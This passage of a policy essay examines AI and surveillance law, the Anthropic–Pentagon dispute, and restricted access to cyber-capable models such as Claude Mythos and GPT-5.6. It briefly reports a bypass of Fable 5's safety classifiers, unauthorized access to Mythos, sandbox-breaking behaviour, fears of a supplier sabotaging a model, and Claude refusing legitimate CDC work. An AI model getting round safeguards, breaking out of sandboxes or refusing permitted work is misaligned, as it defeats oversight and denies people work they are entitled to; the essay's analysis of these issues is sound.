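Suppose the FBI connected a reliable AI to the messages it already holds. An agent could ask, "Which of these targets' contacts are organising protests?" The AI would have to read thousands of people's messages to answer, yet the question contains no American's name, phone number or email address. Approval and counting now largely depend on whether a search uses such identifiers, so the question might need no approval and might not be counted in the yearly total. The filter tool similarly led agents from a foreign target to an American without their having to type a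 name. A useful query log for an AI would have to record the question, whose messages the AI read and whom its answer identified.

Prior approval would also need to change. A lawyer can decide whether specific facts justify a search for one named person, but nobody knows whom an open question will identify until the AI has answered it. The AI could first report only how many Americans its answer would name, then release the names after a second approval. This would resemble the warrant proposals that let agents check for contact with a target before they ask to read anything. It would work less well if the number was sensitive, or if the answer described someone precisely enough to identify her without a name.

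Reviewers can audit every search today partly because there are so few. At 7,413 searches a year, they review about 20 a day, compared with more than 9,000 a day if there were 3.4 million. Software that submitted its own follow-up questions could easily push the total back up to that level. One possible response, based on the limits on batch jobs, is to require a lawyer to approve the whole series of questions before it starts.

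Some of the protection depends on the system being a database. An auditor can repeat a search and read the same messages. An AI, however, could correctly infer from many harmless messages that a particular official is leaking to a journalist, even though nobody wrote this down. The auditor would then have to judge an inference, and deleting the messages would not make the FBI agent forget it. The FBI's searches also cover only the communications of about 10,600 targets. A more general oracle might work out the same facts from other information, so restricting its access to any one database would protect people less.

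Outside bodies can also hold the FBI to its rules, and a private oracle might have no such oversight. The surveillance court can restrict or end the FBI's access, and Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it. A company could require the same written reasons, approvals and audits for its own oracle, but unless a law required them, it could drop them when they became inconvenient.

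## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance

A company that supplies an AI system can also limit what its customers ask, even when the customer is a government. Anthropic barred the US Department of Defense from using its AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal warfare with weapons that operate without human involvement. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop both bans. Anthropic refused, and in early 2026 the government labeled it a risk to national security. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the label was legal, but neither had to decide how much surveillance the law allows.

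### How separate records become a profile

Mass surveillance can use purchased data instead of wiretaps. Two civil-liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT, filed *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) in support of Anthropic to introduce a brief on the data that agencies buy from commercial brokers. The groups argue that AI lets the government use this data to track people's movements, monitor what they say and profile them on a large scale.

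Suppose an agency buys three files about a city, covering phone locations, websites visited and purchases. One record places a phone outside a mosque on a Friday, another shows that someone read about bankruptcy, and a third shows that someone bought a pregnancy test. None of the files contains a name, but the phone spends every night at the same house and every weekday at the same school, and only one teacher lives in that house. If all three files identify the phone by the same number, the agency can infer the teacher's religion and that she may be pregnant and have money troubles, even if she has never told anyone all three.

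Combining records also narrows a search quickly. In a city of one million adults, a fact true of one person in 100 fits 10,000 people. Three unrelated facts of this kind fit only about one person. Related facts would leave more people, but the agency could add a fourth fact.

Analysts could always do this for a few suspects. But if one profile takes two hours, profiling the whole city would take two million hours, or a year's work for about 1,000 analysts. With an AI that can answer questions across all three files, an official could ask, "Which teachers went to the protest and are short of money?" The answer would name people whom nobody had suspected and who might be easy to pressure.

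### What US law allows

The ACLU and CDT argue that no federal statute stops agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to get. The Stored Communications Act limits when phone and internet companies may give customers' records to the government, but it generally doesn't cover brokers who gather similar data from apps. An agency may therefore need a judge's approval to demand a location record from a phone company, but not to buy a similar one from a broker.

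The Fourth Amendment's effect is less certain. In the 1970s, the Supreme Court ruled that it does not protect certain information people give to businesses, such as bank records and the phone numbers they dial. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court declined to extend that rule to phone-location histories, because they reveal so much about a person's life. Police now generally need a warrant to get these histories from a phone company. But the case was about records the government had forced a company to hand over, and the Court did not decide whether the government needs a warrant to buy similar records.

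It is also unclear whether combining records is itself a search. In 2021, a federal appeals court held that Baltimore's police carried out a search when they used aerial photographs to work out where people had been. The same reasoning could apply to a profile that an AI assembles from purchased data. But the police had commissioned those photographs, whereas brokers collect their data whether or not the government buys it.

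These gaps matter because the Pentagon's reassurances depend on the law. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). But a promise to obey the law doesn't rule out buying the records and combining them if doing so is legal.

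### From a contract to a blacklist

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the Pentagon's terms of use were looser than the public ones and allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always included the two bans. At first, the department did not treat the bans as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

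That autumn, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

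On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was essential to national security.

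Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence.

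Formal notices under two statutes followed, dated 3 March, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. On 4 March, the day after the designation became official, Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to an agreement. Michael had also written the memo calling the company an unacceptable threat.

### The case for leaving the decision to officials

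The Pentagon mainly argues that a supplier undermines democratic control when it forbids a lawful use, because it replaces public policy with its own. Voters elect the president, and Congress writes the laws that bind the armed forces. When Hegseth announced the designation, he said that the president and the American people would decide the military's future, "not unelected tech executives".

The Pentagon also argues that a supplier's veto is dangerous during operations, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to return a phone call. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans.

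In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends this position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of an essential system keeps control over lawful military uses.

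That argument would be strong if Anthropic could interfere during an operation, but there is little evidence that it can. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once it is running on the department's systems. The government stopped relying on the risk of such interference and argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version before delivering it. The department tests each new version before using it, but testing might miss a well-hidden change.

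Michael has also described the restrictions more broadly than the court did. On CNBC on 20 November, he said that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). In the California case, it was undisputed that Anthropic was insisting on only the two bans by the end of the negotiations.

Secrecy also makes officials harder to hold to account. The ACLU and CDT argue that existing legal protections against surveillance are hard to enforce and easy to abuse. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Section 702 surveillance because the people suing could not show that the government would intercept their communications. Someone whose profile exists only on a classified network would face the same obstacle.

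### The case for a supplier's right to refuse

Anthropic argues that AI changes what surveillance can do in ways that existing law, as Amodei told Michael, "was not written to address". When only a few analysts could read purchased records, lawmakers had less reason to regulate what agencies might learn by combining millions of them. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

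Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because Claude was not yet reliable enough for them. A more reliable model would weaken that objection but strengthen the objection to surveillance, because an accurate profile reveals more about a person and is more useful to anyone who wants to control her.

Critics can reply that if the law is out of date, Congress should change it, and that a company that fills the gap with its own restrictions makes policy for everyone without a vote or a public hearing. But Congress may take years, and in the meantime a company that drops its restrictions would be helping to build the surveillance it objects to. Amodei wants legislation too, and has called for regulation of all the leading US AI companies, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

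The company also claims an ordinary seller's right to decline a sale. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic's refusal isn't really a veto, because the Pentagon can buy elsewhere.

Leaving a supplier is harder, though, when the customer already depends on its product. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that Claude was deeply embedded in military systems and that the Pentagon was still using it to support its bombing campaign in Iran a month after the break. The longer a department relies on one model, the more power the supplier gains through its terms, even if it never sought any.

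### Two courts, two answers

On 26 March, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic, and on 27 August she ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the statute before her, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. Michael had written in his memo that the risk increased partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

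On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under the other statute while the case continued. It considered financial harm to one company less serious than having judges manage how the military gets vital AI during a war (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*).

On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and permitted under its contract. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the statute depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

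Much of the disagreement is over the word "manipulate." The statute in the Washington case covers the risk that someone might "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority read the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control" (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Anthropic objects that this reading turns a law against hostile foreigners into one that could apply to any government contractor. It has a point, since every software company arranges how its product works. But the government needs some protection against a supplier that secretly builds in a refusal, whatever its motives.

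The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic in California (Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, *Brief of Amici Curiae*, 2026). In Washington, its supporters included retired senior officers and 149 former judges. Many of these supporters were defending free speech or fair procedure, so their support doesn't show that they want AI companies to set surveillance policy.

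On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, including by the full court. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably hear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

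As of the start of December 2026, the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld still applies. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it. Neither court decided whether an agency may use AI to build profiles from purchased data.

### Whether supplier terms can prevent misuse

A ban works only if someone notices when a customer breaks it. Anthropic can't see the questions the Pentagon asks Claude and has no technical way to enforce its terms there. The national-security version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but the company can't see the scores either. If an officer used Claude to profile protesters, Anthropic would probably find out only from a leak, a lawsuit or a customer who chose to tell it.

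An independent inspector could read the risk scores and the questions behind them, as Justice Department lawyers review the FBI's searches. The Pentagon could then keep its operations secret from the company while someone outside the chain of command checked whether it was following the terms. But the inspector would need legal authority to enter classified systems, which a supplier's contract can't easily grant.

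The company could instead train Claude to refuse. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. These refusals didn't require Anthropic to monitor each question, but they blocked legitimate work.

Refusals would also be an unreliable safeguard against surveillance. If an officer asks where one phone was on Tuesday, the question could be part of a kidnapping investigation or of a programme that tracks everyone. Claude would need to see the whole series of questions to tell which, and the officer could split the series between several accounts.

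The D.C. Circuit's ruling also makes trained refusals legally risky. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judges relied partly on Anthropic's control over Claude's training and on Claude's reported refusals of government requests. A supplier can't detect misuse if it relies on its contract alone, but training the model to enforce the ban may give the Pentagon grounds to blacklist the supplier. The supplier could reduce that risk by disclosing in advance what the model will refuse and letting the Pentagon test it, but the Pentagon could then reject the model.

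The two sides would also have to agree on what the ban means. Anthropic might count a database of every protester's movements as mass surveillance, while the Pentagon might call it lawful analysis of commercial data. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the Pentagon's lawyers would normally decide, and few outsiders would learn the answer. If Anthropic had the final say, the Pentagon would have good reason to worry about a veto. A contract could define the banned use more precisely, for example as combining location and browsing records about more than 100 Americans without a court order. It could also name an independent arbitrator with a security clearance.

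Even a clear, enforceable ban covers only one company's model. Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. According to a leaked memo that the government cited in court, Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly agreed on with the department was "safety theater". He runs a competitor, so his opinion is weak evidence of what OpenAI's terms allow. By June, the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems (Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026)).

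If four companies could do the work and each had an even chance of refusing, all four would refuse only about 6% of the time. Even that figure assumes they decide independently, but each knows that a rival may take the contract. Refusal can still delay a programme or force an agency to use a worse model. Anthropic's refusal also made the Pentagon's demand public, which gave courts, civil-liberties groups and voters a chance to respond.

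Finally, somebody has to hold the supplier to its own rules. Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose and a duty to its shareholders, but the public has no vote on its terms. It had already given up most of its restrictions on the Pentagon in private negotiations. It says the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue, and its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). Investors might value its reputation for keeping the bans, but they could also press it to drop them.

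Congress could give people more dependable protection by requiring a warrant before an agency buys sensitive records or uses AI to combine them into profiles of Americans. Such a law would apply whichever company supplied the model. It would narrow what every contract permitting "all lawful uses" allows, without giving any supplier a veto. The government would still need someone to check that agencies obeyed the law on classified networks.

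## Restricted access to Claude Mythos

The argument over Claude Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, has been about who may use it, whereas Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about what a customer may ask. Anthropic released the model in April 2026 under vetted access, which limits it to users approved by the operator or a government. In June the US government took over part of the decision about whom to approve. By December both Anthropic and OpenAI were taking applications for access to their strongest cybersecurity tools.

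### Why it matters who gets the list first

Engineers can't deliberately repair a flaw they don't know about, and until they repair it, someone else may find it and break in. An accurate list of previously unknown flaws in a hospital's records system would help the hospital's engineers fix them, but it would be just as useful to an extortionist.

Its value therefore depends on timing. Suppose the engineers need P days to repair a flaw once they know about it, and an attacker needs A days to make use of it. If the engineers get the list L days before the attacker, the flaw is open to attack for

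max(0, P − A − L) days.

With P = 60 and A = 10, the hospital is exposed for 50 days if both sides get the list on the same day. A 30-day head start for the engineers reduces the exposure to 20 days, and a 50-day head start prevents it. If the attacker gets the list 30 days before the engineers, L is −30 and the exposure lasts 80 days.

Mythos is only partly an oracle. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes it as a general-purpose model for coding and "agentic" work, meaning tasks that it carries out itself over many steps. It can find flaws, write repairs for them, and run simulated attacks to test a system's defences. A system that only listed flaws would raise the same problem of who sees the list first, though its readers would need more skill to use it.

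### Project Glasswing

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing in early April to give defenders a head start with the first version, Claude Mythos Preview. Its launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The list price was $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Volunteers who maintain free software might struggle to pay that without the credits.

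Anthropic also promised to share what it learned with the whole industry. But its overview of the project doesn't say how soon a partner must report a flaw in someone else's software, or to whom. Most large systems contain code that outsiders wrote, so partners are likely to find such flaws. If a bank's engineers find a flaw in a free program that rival banks also use, they could fix their own copy and keep quiet. Vetting the bank beforehand would do little to prevent this, because it controls who may use the model without requiring them to share what they find.

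The vetting failed on launch day, when a small group of outsiders gained access to the model, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. On 23 April, Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the group still had access but had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

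Anthropic had approved organisations, but their individual employees use the model. Suppose 50 organisations each let 20 employees use it, and each employee has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of letting an outsider gain access. The chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.9999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 10%. With 200 organisations, it is about 33%. With 100,000, there would be about 200 breaches a year on average. Keeping the scheme small makes it easier to protect but excludes most defenders.

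Anthropic faces this trade-off because it thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. It took a modest step towards wider access on 2 June, when it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations, from more than 15 countries, would get access once they met its security requirements. The group included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

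### The government's directive of June 2026

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had safety classifiers to block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

On the afternoon of 12 June, an export-control directive barred every foreign national from using either version, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by the end of the week it had switched both versions off for everyone, including American defenders.

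The government acted after Amazon's researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In the company's tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which the directive did not cover. Anthropic was assessing its own product, however, and the administration said the company had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns. Still, if the tests were sound, the directive deprived defenders of a useful tool while doing very little to hinder attackers.

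Access returned in stages. In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without an export licence to the organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter at length. To deal with the bypass, Anthropic worked with the government on an improved classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often.

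The government lifted the controls on 30 June but kept some influence over who could use Mythos. Fable returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests. By then, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to some American organisations and was still coordinating with the government over access for the other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones. It had also promised officials earlier access to its future models and their safeguards.

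### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced a similar demand without a formal order. At the government's request, it limited the 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the number at around 20 companies.

Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation, whereas Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the government had to clear customers first. OpenAI controlled access unless officials could refuse a customer, in which case the officials controlled it and nobody outside knew on what grounds they decided. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* describes case-by-case approval with no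 clear criteria.

TechSpot also gives the administration's reported reason, which was to let US intelligence agencies identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model. This is a sensible aim, but an agency that learns early of a weakness in widely used software could either warn the maker or stay silent and use the weakness to spy on foreigners who run the software.

OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a temporary step while officials worked out a regular process under an executive order of 2 June. It objected to making such approval the default, because that would keep the best tools from cyber defenders and partners abroad. The preview lasted 13 days, and the general release followed on 9 July.

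### Astra and the rules in December 2026

OpenAI now runs its own vetted-access scheme, Daybreak. On 10 August it introduced two access levels, Blue and Red, for approved defenders, along with a version of GPT-5.6 that refuses fewer security requests (OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026)). Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates, because a request to test one's own system can look much like a request to attack someone else's.

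OpenAI restricted its next model, GPT-6 Astra, more tightly. Astra is the first model the company has rated "critical" for cybersecurity, which means it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI started releasing it on 3 September, but limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reports that the group includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name its members. The company plans to widen access through Daybreak Blue once it is confident that the model helps defenders without adding too much risk.

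Keeping the testers' names secret may protect them from being targeted. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether OpenAI has favoured big customers, which it has a commercial reason to do because it regards defensive cybersecurity as an important source of revenue.

Anthropic released the current version, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Organisations apply for access through its Cyber Verification Program, and Anthropic assigns each one a tier that determines what security work it may do with the model. By 1 December, verified US public-sector teams could also use it on Amazon's government cloud. Customers on the Claude Enterprise plan can have Mythos scan their code through a product called Claude Security without going through the verification programme (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). They receive the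 results of the scan but can't use the model freely.

Outside testers also depend on the company for access. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. But *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests two months earlier, for the first time. Because Anthropic could exclude it again, the institute has some reason to be careful about how it criticises the models it does test.

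### The argument for keeping control of the model

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane of Oxford University set out the reasoning behind such schemes years before Mythos. Shevlane proposes that developers keep an AI model on their own servers and let people use it remotely, under rules about who may use it and for what. The developer must also stop users from copying or altering the model, since a user with a copy could remove the rules.

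He argues that holding back only some technical details doesn't work for a tool with both good and bad uses, because people will know either too little to use it at all or enough to use it however they like. Publication is also permanent, whereas a developer that keeps the model can watch how people use it and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

The events of June support his last point. Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable from everyone on the day it was told to, which would have been impossible if people had been running their own copies. Claude Security is also close to what he had in mind, because it offers a useful service without giving users direct access to the model.

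But the scheme controls access to the model much better than it controls the model's answers. Once a partner has a list of flaws, it can copy, lose or sell the list, and Anthropic can't take it back. Anyone who steals the list can use it without access to Mythos. To protect the answers, a vetted-access scheme would need further rules, such as how partners store their findings and how soon they must tell the maker of the affected software.

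Shevlane anticipates the objection that structured access gives AI developers too much power. He replies that developers don't have to make the decisions alone. Governments or independent bodies could set the standards, or a central hub could host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who may use what. He also distinguishes between "democratising" the use of AI and "democratising" control over how others use it. Publishing a model does only the first. A community that wants to limit harmful uses needs a point where it can enforce the limit.

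That reply is sound within its limits, but the arrangement it supports mostly doesn't exist yet. When the government did step in, it sent Anthropic two documents, neither of which gave the public a say. The first was a directive with no details of the security concern, and the second was a letter whose list of approved users could change at any time.

Shevlane also doubts that free access would help the powerless. He compares it to selling handcuffs to everyone, which mainly helps the police because they have the authority to arrest people. This comparison is less convincing for software flaws, because an extortionist needs no legal authority to shut down a hospital's computers. Free access to a model like Mythos could therefore give a great deal of power to people who previously had little. That is a better argument for restriction than the handcuffs comparison, but it also means that restriction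 preserves the advantage of those who are already powerful, including governments that would use the flaws themselves.

### Who is left outside

*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, published on 29 June 2026 by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind but objects to restriction as a lasting policy. It argues that rival models will catch up anyway, so the main long-term effect is to concentrate control in a few companies and US agencies. Officials can also use safety measures to punish a company they dislike, and Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon made that suspicion harder to dismiss.

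The think tank would rather put the effort into resilience, particularly faster repair of flaws. It notes that the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. The proposed cut is good evidence that the federal government was neglecting repairs, but not that restricting Mythos caused the neglect. Glasswing was itself a repair programme, and a government could restrict a model and also pay for more engineers.

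The objection that one company chose whom to protect is harder to answer. Anthropic did explain its choice of new partners in general terms. It said that a successful attack on any of their software could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a reasonable test if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with a limited number of places.

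The 100 million figure also favours big countries and global companies. An attack on the only water company in a country of five million people could cut off the entire population and still fall 95 million short. Anthropic didn't treat the figure as a strict minimum, but it didn't publish any other rule that the water company could use to work out whether it qualified. Three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Claude through their cloud services. They run so much of the world's computing that they would probably have qualified anyway, but outsiders can't verify that.

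How much an excluded organisation loses depends on whose software the partners repair. When the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw in Linux, everybody who installs the update is safer, whether or not they were in the project. Other banks gain nothing directly when JPMorganChase fixes its own payment software, and criminals may turn to them as easier targets. Even a shared repair briefly leaves the organisations that are slowest to install it worse off, because publishing it alerts attackers to the flaw in the old version.

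India has a large software industry, but Glasswing had no Indian members at first. Nasscom, the industry's trade body, reportedly wrote to Anthropic arguing that Indian companies maintain code used around the world and should be included (The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026)). Anthropic then included India in the June expansion, without naming the recipients. In November the email company Data Ingenious announced that it had received access to Mythos 5.2, but it didn't disclose its tier.

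India got access partly because its companies matter to customers in other countries. A poorer country that mostly uses other people's software would have a weaker case on those grounds, even though it may have fewer engineers to defend it. In a country with two rival governments, a company that helped either one would be taking sides.

Countries that get access to Claude Mythos still depend on the United States to keep it. The June directive cut off allied defenders overnight, and the Stimson Center expects governments that noticed this to consider Chinese AI instead. They might feel safer with a slightly weaker model that nobody can switch off. If enough of them choose one, the United States will have less influence over how the world uses such systems.

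### How long the head start lasts

Restriction is easier to justify if it is short and defenders use the time well. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027) and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

The Stimson Center cites a separate estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks open models are six to nine months behind the best closed ones. Anyone can download and run an open model, so neither vetting nor a government directive can control who uses it. By his estimate, an open model would match Mythos Preview, which was released in April, between October 2026 and January 2027. But the estimate is for the general gap, and an open model could equal Mythos Preview at ordinary programming and still be worse at finding flaws, which would give defenders more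 time.

The first closed rival needed less time. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it reported that the model was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, while producing about a third as much text. This was OpenAI's own result on one benchmark, and OpenAI said GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. But it suggests that Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor lasted less than three months. The lead over open models matters more to defenders, because OpenAI also had safeguards and approved its most sensitive users.

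Approved defenders can stay ahead of an open model that has only reached the level of Mythos Preview, because newer versions of Mythos find more flaws. Help Net Security quotes an engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, as saying that Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice what Mythos 5.1 had in comparable scans. But the open model could still find any flaw that Mythos Preview found in April and nobody has repaired.

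Whether six to nine months is enough therefore depends on how quickly the flaws are repaired. Some of the pilot's participants reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Anthropic hasn't published how serious they were or how many have been fixed. If the owners together repaired 500 a day, they would need about eight and a half months, nearly all of the longer estimate. At 1,000 a day, they would need a little over four months.

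Finding flaws has become much quicker. The consultancy Booz Allen reported that one analyst with Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. People who know each system still have to check the results and approve repairs, and Anthropic expects this to be the bottleneck. A few hundred more engineers may therefore help more than an extra month of secrecy. Early access to the list of flaws would do very little for a hospital with no engineers to spare.

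### Appeals, published criteria and a public allocator

The easiest improvement would be to publish the criteria for access. They could cover how many people depend on an organisation, how much of its country it serves, how well it protects its findings and how quickly it can repair a flaw. The water company could then see whether it was turned down because it had too few customers or too few engineers, and a donor could help with a shortage of engineers. Researchers could compare the criteria with the organisations admitted, at least if someone independent could see a confidential list of names. Dishonest applicants could also use the criteria to decide what to pretend, so the operator would still have to check their claims.

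An outside appeal would correct some bad decisions, but it would have to be fast. If the head start lasts eight months and an appeal takes three, a successful applicant gets only five months of it. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted just 13 days. An appeals body would also need to know why someone had been refused, and in June the government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence of the bypass. Anthropic has called for a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts, and accepts that this process should let the government block unsafe releases.

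A public body that decided who gets access would be answerable to voters, but mainly those of one country. Lutnick's annex also shows that a government can run an access list with as little explanation as a company gives. Foreign applicants would have the most to gain from a body run jointly by several countries. Any such body should be separate from the intelligence agencies, which may want flaws in foreign software to stay unfixed.

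If a single allocator replaced the companies' separate schemes, applicants would lose the second chance they have now. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each wrongly refuse 20% of deserving applicants and wrongly admit 1% of malicious ones, and their mistakes are independent. If applicants try both companies, 4% of the deserving ones are refused twice and about 2% of the malicious ones get in. A single allocator with the same error rates would admit only 1% of malicious applicants, but it would refuse 20% of deserving ones, five times as many as before. An appeals process that reversed three-quarters of those wrongful refusals would cut them to 5%, but it would also need to keep out the malicious applicants the allocator had caught.

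## Grok and Chinese chatbots: owners and states that shape the answers

Most people will never apply for access to a model like Mythos. They ask a public chatbot, and its owner decides what kind of answer they get. An operator can exploit this third decision by giving favoured traders an answer early, or by giving everyone the same answer at the same time but leaving out what it chooses.

A true average can hide the regions that end up worse off, as with the ministry that published only the national harvest figure. Suppose a hospital reform will cut waiting times by ten weeks in six regions and lengthen them by ten weeks in four others of equal size. A patient in one of the four asks a chatbot whether the reform will shorten waits, and it replies that the average wait will fall by two weeks.

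### Five ways to change an answer

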